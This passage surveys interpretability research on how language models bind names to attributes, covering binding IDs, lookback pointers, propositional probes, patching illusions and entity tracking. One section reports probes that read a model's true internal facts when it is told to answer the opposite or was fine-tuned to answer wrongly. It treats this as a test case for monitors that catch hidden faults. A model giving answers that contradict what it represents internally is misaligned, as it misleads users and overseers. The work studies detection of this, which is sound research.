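Feng and Steinhardt left open what the IDs consist of. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) argue in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* that an ID mainly encodes whether an item came first, second, third and so on. They used texts that put seven objects in seven boxes, such as one beginning "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asked what one of the boxes contained. They collected the activations at the box's letter in the question and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama-2-7B, the activations lay along one direction in the order in which the text had introduced the boxes.

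Shifting the first box's activation along this direction made the model name objects from further down the list. In one text, the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Asked about the first box, the model answered stone, map, map, string, watch and meat as the shift grew from one step to six, skipping the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each position in the list occupies a range along the direction, so steps of equal size can land twice in one range and miss another. This agrees with the continuous space of IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found.

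This result is compatible with position independence, because order differs from position. When Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start, every box moved to a later position but kept its place in the order. The value along the direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. Position independence also concerns a later stage. Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations after the model had written the IDs into them, so their test can't show where the IDs came from.

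The direction still encodes order when the text doesn't put any object in a box. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention the same objects and boxes without saying that any object was in a box. The first object and the first box still had similar values, and the correlation across pairs was only slightly lower than in the original texts. In the original texts, the first object belongs in the first box, so a model that only tracked order would look the same as one that tracked which object was in which box. Dai and colleagues therefore say that the direction encodes order rather than the relation between object and box.

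### The attention heads that find the answer

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced how the information travels. They also used seven boxes, and worked out which attention heads in LLaMA-7B pass information to one another on the way to the answer. They ended up with 72 heads in four groups, which work in sequence:

1. Heads at the first mention of the box, in the list, collect information from that part of the text.
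2. Heads at the box's letter in the question pick this up and work out the place of the right object.
3. Heads at the last token bring the place there.
4. Other heads at the last token use the place to attend to the object, and copy the object itself into the prediction.

Prakash and colleagues kept 72 heads intact and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Accuracy stayed at 66%, the same as the whole model's. When they kept random sets of 72 heads instead, accuracy was close to zero.

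To check that the middle groups of heads carry a position rather than a word, the researchers patched those heads from a text that asked about its third box into a text that asked about its first. The model then tended to name the third object in the text that received the patch. That object wasn't the right answer to either question, so the patch can't have carried over an answer. The simplest explanation is that it carried the position "third".

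The same heads accounted for most of the accuracy in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Two of these versions, trained further on arithmetic, answered 82% of the questions correctly. The original 72 heads alone reached 72% to 73% in those two versions, and the rest of the improvement over the original model required additional heads that performed the same functions.

### Pointers and addresses

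At some point the model has to match two IDs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses terms from programming to describe how attention does this, through a mechanism called a lookback. The model writes a piece of information, the payload, into the activation at one token, along with an address that marks where it is stored. A later token holds a copy of the address, called a pointer. When the model needs the information, attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the payload.

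The matching takes place in the part of attention that sets the weights. For a later token t and an earlier token s, an attention head computes

score(t, s) = (W_Q h_t) · (W_K h_s)

where h_t and h_s are the activations and W_Q and W_K are learned matrices. A high score gives token s a large weight. The pointer in h_t and the address in h_s therefore don't need to be the same vector. They only need a large inner product after the two matrices have transformed them. This would also explain how an entity's ID vector can match its attribute's without being equal to it.

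Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and asked it what one of the characters believes a container holds. The right answer was "unknown" if that character hadn't filled the container. When the answer was a drink, they found two lookbacks in a row. The activation at "beer" contains the order IDs of the character and the object (first character, first object) as an address, and the order ID of the drink (first drink) as a payload. A question about Bob's bottle creates a matching pointer at the last token, which retrieves "first drink". That order ID then acts as a second pointer and retrieves the word "beer".

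One experiment separates the two stages. In the original story, the answer to a question about Carla's cup is "coffee". A second story introduces Carla before Bob and uses new drinks, so the answer to the same question is "tea". Patching the last token's activation from the second story into the first between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", because at that stage the activation holds only "first drink", which in the original story is beer. Patching it after layer 56 produced "tea", because by then the model has already fetched the word.

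Another experiment changed the order IDs at the names and objects early in the process, in layers 20 to 34. This reversed the answer only when the researchers froze the activations at the drinks. When those activations could update, the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, much as exchanging both sets of IDs had no effect in the Alice and Bob example.

Prakash and colleagues obtained similar results in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. They chose models that did well on the task and analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, so the results don't show what goes wrong when binding fails. They also found the second lookback at nearly the same layers using BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, but they couldn't run all of the tests on it.

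### How the accounts fit together

The four studies describe parts of the same process, which for Alice and Bob would go roughly as follows. As the model reads the text, each name and country acquires an ID that reflects its place in the order. The activation at "Thailand" also acquires a copy of Bob's ID. When the question mentions Bob, attention recovers his ID from his first mention and passes it to the last token, where it matches the copy at "Thailand". Through a second match, the model retrieves the country, from which it gets "Bangkok".

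No single experiment has followed this text through every step. The account combines results from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and from three kinds of text, and the results don't fully agree. Feng and Steinhardt treat the ID at "Thailand" as one vector, while the 2025 study divides it into an address and a payload with separate jobs. The 2025 study may be describing the same mechanism in more detail, because Feng and Steinhardt edited all layers at once and couldn't have seen two stages.

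A larger limitation is that an ID links two things without recording how they are related. If "cats" and "dogs" shared an ID in "cats chase dogs", the ID would link them to the same event, but the model would need something more to record which animal does the chasing. All of these texts also state simple facts that never change, and none of them has one clause inside another.

### Reading the pairs as propositions

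If bound tokens have matching IDs, a researcher could read the pairs from the activations without asking the model. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt built a tool that does this for Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions (*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, 2024). Given a text about two people, it produces statements such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and WorksAs(Bob, nurse).

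Finding the subspace that contains the IDs is the hard part. Feng and colleagues start with a text with two name-country pairs and move both IDs to their midpoint by adding half of the difference Δ to the first and subtracting half from the second. The model can then no longer distinguish the pairs and gives each answer a probability of about one half. Next, they separate the names by adding a small vector x to one and subtracting it from the other, and do the same to the countries with a vector y. F(x, y) is the average probability of the right answer.

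Pushing only the names achieves nothing, because the countries still share an ID and there is nothing to match. The answer improves only if x and y match each other. The simplest function that behaves like this is

F(x, y) = ½ + xᵀHy

where H is a matrix that specifies which directions for names match which directions for countries. Differentiating F once with respect to x and once with respect to y gives H. The real F is more complicated, but the same derivative gives an approximation to H near x = y = 0. Feng and colleagues then use singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in H by strength, and keep the top 50 out of 5,120.

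They tested this subspace by swapping its contents between people in texts about three people. The model's pairings switched accordingly, even for the third person, although they had calculated H from texts about only two. When they used subspaces trained with distributed alignment search, also on texts about two people, they could switch the pairings of the first two people but not those of the second and third.

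The tool first runs simple linear probes at each token to detect names, countries, foods and occupations. It then compares each attribute with every name, using only the parts of their activations that lie in the binding subspace, and assigns the attribute to the most similar name. The type of attribute determines the relation, so a country means "lives in" and an occupation means "works as". This shortcut wouldn't work for "Alice chases Bob", where both participants are people.

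Feng and colleagues built the probes from texts that followed a fixed template, then tested them on short stories with the same facts and on Spanish translations of those stories. GPT-3.5 wrote both the stories and the translations, and the researchers used some of each to set the thresholds for detecting words. Each text contained six facts. The overlap score in the table is the number of statements that appear in both the probe's list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. A tool that found all six attributes but guessed whose they were would average about 0.36. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model directly about each fact.

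| Text | All six facts right: probes | All six facts right: asking | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, after "Always answer the opposite." | 98% | 7% | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 55% | 4% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
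| Spanish stories, after the same instruction | 24% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The first three rows show that the binding subspace carries over to quite different wording and to another language. Many of the remaining errors came from detecting words rather than pairing them. In Spanish, the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of texts. If the four probes that detect words failed independently, all four would succeed in about 35% of the Spanish texts, compared with the 26% in which the complete tool got everything right.

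The other rows are relevant to monitoring because they cover cases where the model's answers don't match the text. Instructing the model to answer the opposite barely affected the probes, but this is a fairly easy test because a model needs the true facts to give their opposites. Training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish is closer to a hidden fault that a monitor would have to catch. After that training, the probes were still far better than the model's answers, but their exact score fell from 26% to 9%, so the training had some effect on what the probes measure.

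The third case was gender bias. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that gave the gender and occupation of two people, sometimes against the stereotype, and asked the model for each person's gender. Both the model's answers and the binding subspace were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, but the subspace was much less biased. They conclude that some of the bias enters when the model binds the facts and some when it answers. A monitor that reads the bindings would still be affected by the bias that enters during binding.

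They also used the subspace to test whether IDs reflect only order of appearance. In texts that introduced two people and then referred to them as "the former" and "the latter", each phrase had the same ID as the person it meant, whichever phrase came first. IDs can therefore follow meaning when order would give the wrong match, although this evidence comes from plots of a few texts. In a larger analysis, however, order partly influenced the subspace. The model's answers also became less reliable when facts appeared in an unusual order, so the influence of order may be a weakness of the model rather than the probe. With three people, the similarity score often failed to separate the second from the third, an early sign of difficulty with longer lists.

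### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

Much of this evidence comes from editing a few directions and seeing the answer change. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that such an edit can change the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 or −1 depending on some fact, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every normal text, though a later layer would respond if it changed.

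Suppose we now patch along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), from an activation of (1, 0) into one of (−1, 0). Their components along the diagonal are 0.71 and −0.71, so the edit adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (1, 1), and the result is (0, 1). This changes the second number, and so changes the output. The diagonal direction also works as a probe, because an activation's component along it depends on the fact. Yet the model never uses the fact at this point. The same thing can happen in subspaces with more dimensions.

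In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed the earlier paper's argument. They showed that its definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most people would consider correct, and they attributed the illusions found in real models to how the experimenters had trained and evaluated their directions. The first point is reasonable, since information in a network is usually spread over many directions, and a useful direction may well include a part that later layers ignore. But the two-number example remains valid, and a trained direction needs some check for the kind of illusion it shows.

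The binding studies have several checks against this illusion. The simplest is to replace the whole activation. In the example, this turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and the output stays the same, which exposes the illusion. Feng and Steinhardt replaced whole activations when they tested factorizability. The 2025 study of lookbacks patched both whole activations and subspaces, with matching results at the key layers. Its subspace results alone would be suspect, because the researchers had trained the subspaces to produce the predicted answers.

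Feng and Steinhardt's ID vectors are safe for another reason. They are average differences between normal activations and were not chosen for their effect on the output. In the example, the average difference would be (2, 0), and adding it would do nothing. Principal component analysis, which Dai and colleagues used, would also pick out the first number, because only it varies.

The subspace behind the propositional probes looks more vulnerable to the objection, since Feng and colleagues selected it for its effect on the answer, but it passed two tests that the second number in the example would fail. Their method would find that number because later layers respond to it. But the number is 0 in every normal text, so exchanging it between two texts would change nothing, and a probe could learn nothing from it. The subspaces from distributed alignment search, the kind of method the objection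 is aimed at, did not pass both tests. When Feng and colleagues used them in the propositional probes, the probes got at most 1% of texts entirely right, although ordinary overfitting to texts about two people could also explain that.

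## What happens with many entities, or with two facts on one token?

The evidence for binding IDs comes from lists of two or three pairs, or seven at most, in which every token belonged to a single pair. But a contract or a computer program can introduce dozens of names, so a model that finds each name by its place in the order has to distinguish the eleventh from the twelfth. A token can also belong to two facts at once, as "food" does in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food".

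### Three ways to find an answer

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes three mechanisms, one of which is order. The mechanisms differ in what the vector at the last token holds just before the model fetches the answer. Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves.

- The positional mechanism holds the place of the right group, "fourth", and fetches the item from that place. This is the order ID of the earlier studies.
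- The lexical mechanism holds the word from the question, "Tim", and fetches the item whose token carries a copy of "Tim".
- The reflexive mechanism holds a pointer to the answer itself and fetches the token that the pointer matches, "tea".

All three lead to "tea", so the model's normal answers can't show which one it uses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second text, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asked what Ann loves. They patched the last token's activation from this text into the first one. Each mechanism now predicts a different answer:

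| Mechanism | What the patch carries | Where that leads in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second" | Joe's group | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ann's group | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | the word "pie" | pie |
| Patch has no effect | nothing that matters | Tim's group | tea |

The reflexive mechanism is useful, even though the model has to find the answer before it can point to it, because some questions can't be answered lexically. Attention only reaches earlier tokens. When the question is what Tim loves, the lexical mechanism can work because "tea" comes after "Tim" in the list, so the vector at "tea" can hold a copy of "Tim". But the vector at "Tim" was complete before "tea" appeared, so if the question is who loves tea, searching for a token marked "tea" won't find the answer. The vector at "tea" can, however, hold a pointer back to "Tim". The word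 "tea" in the question picks up this pointer from "tea" in the list and passes it to the last token, which uses it to find "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this route in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They blocked attention from the word in the question to the same word in the list and to the token after it. When the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came later in the group, so that the lexical mechanism could find it, accuracy was still 90% even when they blocked attention from the word in the question to every entity in the list.

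The patched activation holds a pointer to the answer "pie" rather than the finished answer, and it works only if the word it points to is in the first text. To test this, they changed the second text so that its answer was a word absent from the first, such as "cod". The model didn't produce "cod" after the patch, as it would have if the activation held the finished answer. It did produce "cod" when they patched one layer later, after the model had fetched the answer.

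### Twenty groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran these patches on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They wrote ten tasks, most of which put three items in each group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano". All nine models did two of the tasks, and two models did all ten. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups.

The model relied on the positional mechanism when the patch carried a position at the start or end of the list. For positions in the middle of the list, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the model relied mainly on the other two. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the requested item came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last. For items in the middle of a group, the model used both. One would expect this pattern if information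 can only flow forwards.

Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the position that the patch carried. The signal for the middle of the list is therefore blurred rather than missing. The blur worsened as the list grew from 3 groups to 20. Longer lists also have more tokens, so the researchers padded the short lists with filler to match the length of the 20-group lists. This barely changed the results, so the number of entities matters more than the length of the text.

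A blurred signal doesn't have to cause mistakes. According to Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's slides, *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, accuracy stayed above 98% as the number of groups grew. In ordinary text, all three mechanisms point to the same item, and two precise signals can make up for a blurred one. The patches make the signals conflict, so the 20% is the share of conflicts in which the model follows position. It is weak evidence of how much position contributes when the signals agree.

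Other models fail with far fewer pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured the number of pairs at which a model's accuracy falls halfway from its single-pair level to chance. In the Pythia family this happened at 3 to 6 pairs, with no consistent improvement between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters reached the test's limit of 24 pairs. Feng and Steinhardt had found binding IDs in the larger Pythia models, so having binding IDs evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can bind many pairs.

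### A formula for the mixture

If the three mechanisms are the whole story, their predictions should combine into the model's actual output. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. In the example with Ann and Joe, these are 2, 1 and 3. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the requested item in group i the score

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

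and convert the scores into probabilities. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the strength of each signal, and those for the lexical and reflexive signals vary with the group they point to. The width σ also varies with the place in the list. If σ is half a place, the curve at the neighbouring group is only 14% as high as at its peak. If σ is three places, it is 95% as high, so the positional signal hardly favours the right group over the next one.

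They fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B, using the average result of 150 patches for each of the 8,000 possible combinations of the three places, and tested it on combinations left out of the fitting. The table gives the similarity between the formula's probabilities and the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version of the formula | First item requested | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
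| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All three, but position marks one exact group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only position, marking one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95, which the researchers describe as 95% agreement. The score measures overlap between two sets of probabilities, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicted 95% of answers. Giving every group equal probability scores 0.50. Exact position alone averages 0.44, which is lower because it puts all the probability on one group, often the wrong one. The ablations match the argument about the direction of attention. Removing the lexical signal barely lowers the score when the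 model has to name the first item in a group, and removing the reflexive signal lowers it only slightly when the model has to name the last.

Fits to Qwen2.5 7B and to a second task gave similar results. The pattern also held when the wording was randomly changed, such as by replacing "is in" with "was left in".

To approximate longer documents, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. In Gemma 2 2B, the mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same even when the text was ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical signal weakened and more of the answers depended on position, even though the positional signal also blurred. At 10,000 tokens, hardly any positional information was left for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that this loss may help explain why models miss facts in the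 middle of long texts. They ran the experiment on one model and one task, with filler that deliberately contained nothing to keep track of.

The lexical mechanism suggests that a model may record a pairing by copying one word into the vector at the other, which the binding ID experiments had seemed to rule out. With two pairs, positions in the order are so distinct that such copies hardly affect the answer. With 20 pairs, a monitor that read only the order IDs would often assign an attribute to a neighbour of the correct entity.

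### Why the middle of a list blurs

The blur may come from how models space out the places in a list. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, compared a model's last-token vectors for two questions about the same text, one about its first fact and one about its second. The difference, averaged over many texts, should represent "one place further on". Zhou added this averaged vector once, to a question about the first fact in a text with new names and foods. If the text began with Petra eating buckwheat and Freya eating amaranth, the model should now answer "amaranth" when asked what Petra eats.

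In tests of every possible move between four facts, the right vector produced the predicted answer in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. The vector contains no names or foods from the new text, so the answer must come from that text.

Places follow the order of facts rather than names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but the subject of the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the model's vector for the question was closer to its usual vector for the fact's place than to its usual vector for the name's place.

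In lists of up to eight facts, the places form a chain, with neighbours closer together towards the end. In a simple model where the added vector misses its target by random noise with standard deviation σ in each direction, the probability that it lands closer to a neighbour at distance d is Φ(−d/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 2% when d is 4σ and 16% when d is 2σ. In the three language models, the distance to the nearest neighbour explained 82% of the variation in how reliably the added vectors reached each place. The first place was the easiest to reach, and in most lists reliability recovered slightly at the last one, perhaps because it has a neighbour on only one side.

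Zhou also studied roles, which binding IDs leave out. For facts such as "Alice loves Bob", the vector for a question depended on which fact it was about and on whether it asked for the lover or the person loved. These two properties explained 65% to 82% of the variation between question vectors. This describes how the model represents the question, but doesn't show how it stores the roles in the fact itself.

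### Newer designs rely less on order

Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the mixture as a "universal strategy", but all nine of their models encode position in the same way. They use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, in every layer. Many newer models vary this from layer to layer, and some leave position out of the layers that attend to the whole text. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching experiment on 22 models of both kinds and calculated the ratio

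r = P / (L + R)

from the number of answers that followed the positional (P), lexical (L) and reflexive (R) predictions.

Every model with uniform RoPE had a higher ratio than every model with a mixed design, although the gap between the groups was narrow (0.59 against 0.53). At the extremes, position accounted for 65% of these answers in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. Zhou's results agree only partly. A fact's place explained less of the variation between questions in Gemma 3, which has a mixed design, than in Qwen or Llama, but Zhou's vectors redirected Gemma's answers more often than Llama's.

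Released models differ in many ways besides position encoding, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. Removing position information from the layers that attend to the whole text cut the ratio from 0.30 to 0.14. A linear probe for an item's place in the list fell from 95% to 83% accuracy, while a probe for the item's partner stayed at 99%.

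The change lowers accuracy when names are alike. In one test, the model had to find the value for one of four keys, each made of four words. When the keys had two words in common, the small model with uniform RoPE scored 85% and the mixed design 57%. But when the model had to return several values for one key, the mixed design scored 81% and uniform RoPE 35%. A model that matches by content will find everything relevant but can confuse two similar names that it could tell apart by order.

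### Two entities on one token

In the examples so far, each token has carried information about one fact at a time. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a token can describe two entities at once. They ran Qwen3-32B on 10,000 texts, each describing eight characters. Each description was four sentences long and implied one of 15 traits, such as patience, without naming it. They took a middle layer's activation at each full stop and used it to try to predict the trait of every character introduced by then.

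An ordinary linear probe has one direction for "patient", wherever it looks. But "this character is patient" and "the previous character was patient" might lie in different directions. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore built a probe with several sets of directions, which they call slots, and a router for each character that chooses between them. For an activation h, the router for character e gives slot k the weight α, the slot scores the traits with its own matrix W, and the probe adds up the weighted scores:

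α = softmax(Rₑᵀh)

p = softmax(Σₖ αₖ Wₖᵀh)

Here Rₑ is the router's learned matrix, softmax turns scores into probabilities, and p is the predicted probability of each trait. If Alice's description comes just before Bob's, then at a full stop in Bob's description, Bob's router might select slot 1 and Alice's router slot 2. The slots' roles were not specified in advance, and the probe learned them by training to predict traits.

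With one slot, the probe was right 29.7% of the time. A second slot raised this to 47.0%, a third to 54.2% and a fourth to 56.3%, and more slots added little. Guessing would give about 7%. These averages include characters from many sentences earlier, which the probe mostly failed to read. It was almost always right about the character being described and did well on the one before. It could also still read the first character deep into the text.

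One slot had specialised in the current character and another in the previous one, regardless of who the characters were. The correlation between the two slots' weights was only 0.11, so they read different directions. The slots also arrange the traits differently. Bogdan and Lindsey measured how similar each pair of traits was within each slot, then compared the two sets of similarities. The sets would match if one slot were a rotated copy of the other, but their correlation was 0.34. Noise in the probe would also lower this figure. The result is still compatible with Wattenberg and Viégas's scheme of one matrix per slot, because a matrix can stretch a space as well as rotate it.

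The same two slots appeared in conversations where the user and the model took turns describing characters. An additional slot held earlier characters that the current speaker had introduced, so it held the user's characters during the user's turns and the model's during the model's turns. A monitor therefore could not read the user's beliefs from one fixed set of directions.

### Present, but used only for some questions

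Bogdan and Lindsey used lists of six characters, beginning with Zed, Alice and Bob, each with a one-word trait. A probe can read Alice's trait from Bob's tokens, but whether the model retrieves it from there depends on the question.

Two tasks used the previous-character slot. In the first, the question was "Who came after Alice?" The researchers made a second list in which Alice and Carol had swapped places, so David came after Alice. They then patched only the tokens for Bob and David, the characters who followed these two. This moved the model's answer from Bob towards David, even though Alice's own tokens hadn't changed. Patching the part of each token that attention matches against had a larger effect than patching the part it copies. The model seems to find Bob by searching for a token marked "the previous character was Alice".

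The second task was to say whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. The researchers added a vector to the token "cool" in Bob's description, computed from average activations to replace "the previous character is tall" with "the previous character is uncool". The model became more likely to report a conflict, but only when they added the vector at the input to the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The comparison between Alice and Bob therefore seems to take place on the token "cool", where both traits are available.

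Two other tasks ignored the slot:

- For the question whether anyone in the list was tall, the researchers patched in activations from a list where Alice was tall. Patching Alice's tokens made the model more likely to say yes. Patching Bob's tokens, which carry her trait in the previous-character slot, had virtually no effect.
- For the name of the tall character, patching the tokens of the characters themselves changed the answer, and patching the tokens of the characters after them did not.

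The first of these results is clearer, because nobody in the original list was tall, so a single sign of a tall character should have been enough for a yes. In the second, the unpatched tokens still linked "tall" with Alice, so the model may have used the slot a little but followed the stronger signal.

These results complicate the second test of recovery, because the same information on the same token can affect one answer and not another. A researcher who patched Bob's tokens and asked only whether anyone was tall would conclude that the model doesn't use Alice's trait there, but asking about conflicts would show that it does. A negative result from patching therefore applies only to the questions the researcher asked.

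### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

Normally, a model can ignore the previous-character slot because it can look up Alice's trait at Alice's own tokens. To prevent this lookup, Bogdan and Lindsey used pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." They then asked models to complete statements such as "Bob is the one who prepares", for which the answer is "drinks".

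The model can't record that Alice prepares food, or that Bob consumes it, until it reaches the token "food". If the vectors at "food" and "drinks" were sums of concepts, both would contain Alice, Bob, prepares and consumes. This is the same ambiguity as with the red square and the blue circle, but within a single token. Simple binding IDs wouldn't help, because both objects would carry the IDs of both people.

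Two control conditions stated the same facts without this difficulty. One gave each fact its own sentence, such as "Alice prepares food." The other put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", so that the model could record each fact at a different name. Most models were almost perfect with separate sentences and did far better with the object first than with the original sentences.

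On the original sentences, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance (50%). Larger models, including Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7, also made frequent errors, and GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet struggled too. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Even a score of 75% wouldn't show that a model had understood the sentences, because the model could record one of the two facts at each object and guess the other.

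The controls are strong evidence, but not proof, that the trouble comes from putting two facts on one token. "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food" is an unusual construction, and both controls use common ones, so part of the difference may come from the models having seen it less in training. The test also measured only the models' answers, not their activations, and required them to answer immediately. A model that can reason in writing first will often restate the sentence as two, which removes the problem.

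It is unknown how the successful models bind the facts. Bogdan and Lindsey offer three possibilities but tested none of them. The model could have one vector for each combination of person and verb, such as Alice-prepares, and add two of these at "food". It could put "Alice" and "prepares" in one slot and "Bob" and "consumes" in another. Or it could avoid the problem by recording one fact at "food" and the other at the next token. Patching only that next token could help test the last possibility, since it should change only one of the two facts if the model works this way.

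## Do models keep an up-to-date record when the facts change?

The binding experiments used texts whose facts stayed true to the end. In many real texts the facts change: people move house, programs overwrite variables, and a recipe turns eggs and flour into batter. Entity tracking means keeping account of the state of entities as a text describes changes to them. Researchers often test it with boxes, as in this short example:

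"The key is in Box 1, the book is in Box 2, and the cup is in Box 3. Put the coin into Box 2. Remove the cup from Box 3. Move the key in Box 1 to Box 2. Box 2 contains the"

The right answer is the book, the coin and the key. A left-to-right model can't change the vector at "key" in the first sentence when the key moves, so any newer record has to be stored at a later token.

### From beakers to boxes

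Early evidence seemed to show that models keep an up-to-date record when the facts change. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) used texts that described seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gave instructions to pour, drain or mix them. They trained linear probes on two models, BART and T5, to read each beaker's final contents from the models' internal representations of the words that first described it. The part of these models that reads the text lets information flow in both directions, so the representation of an early word can include information from later in the text. The probes were correct for 75% of beakers.

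The researchers also tested whether the models used this information. One text described emptying the first beaker, and another described emptying the second. When they copied the second beaker's vectors from the second text into the first text, 75% of the instructions that T5 wrote next were consistent with both beakers being empty. Without the copying, at most 38% were.

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, found that most of the probes' success came from easy cases. In 63% of cases the beaker's contents hadn't changed, and in another 25% the beaker ended up empty, which can be inferred from a single instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker". On the remaining 12%, the probes were right only 3.1% of the time. The copying experiment has the same weakness because it tested only emptying.

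Kim and Schuster designed the box task with seven boxes and up to twelve operations, none of which empties a box outright. When a box's contents had changed, GPT-3.5 often answered correctly, but GPT-3 and Flan-T5 did not. GPT-3.5 had been trained on large amounts of code, and *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) confirmed that such training helps.

Ordinary stories are easier. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested people and models on short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place, asking where an object ended up. On free-response questions, people's accuracy fell from 87% for one stationary object to 65% for three objects with interleaved movements. A Pythia model with only 410 million parameters reached human level on a multiple-choice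 version, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost always right.

Correct answers don't show that a model keeps a record, though, because in stories like these it could often succeed by finding the last sentence that says where the object went.

### A running record, or a search when asked?

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to compare two hypotheses. The model might update a record of all the boxes as it reads, or it might leave the statements separate and gather what it needs once it knows which box the question is about. This matters for interpretability because a monitor can read the current state of the world from a model's activations at any moment only if the model keeps a running record.

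Researchers trained linear probes on the vector at the last word of the text, the "the" in "Box 2 contains the". For each of 100 objects, one probe predicted which of the seven boxes held it, if any, and a second predicted only whether it was in the queried box. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes covering all seven boxes scored below 0.3 on objects mentioned in the text, and the probes for the queried box scored close to 0.9. Guessing would give about 0.12 and 0.5. A third set of probes could detect which objects the text had mentioned, so the model still had information about the other objects but hadn't organised it by box.

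The score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. Most of the objects in a text are outside any given box, so a probe that always answered "no" would do well too. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured how many of a box's objects the probes found, and how often the probes were right when they said that an object was in the box:

| Where the probe reads | Accuracy | Objects in the box that it found | Correct when it said "in the box" |
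|---|---|---|---|
| The last "the", after the question's box number | 89% | 63% | 57% |
| The box number in the question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| The box number in each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |

The last row reports a test of whether the model updates each box separately as it reads, instead of keeping one record of the whole world. Accuracy suggests that it does, but the probes found fewer than a third of the objects, and most of their positive answers were wrong. The contents of the box become readable only at the very end.

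The probes did no better when Tang and colleagues tried them at the full stop before the question, where the model can't yet know which box matters. This suggests that the poor results at the last word weren't just because the model needs only one box by then. A more serious concern is that CodeLlama-13B is bad at this task, and a model that fails to track the boxes is unlikely to have a good record of them. Even when they left out empty boxes, it gave the exact contents at most 29% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern, but it was also right only 26% to 56% of the time on texts in the format that the probes used.

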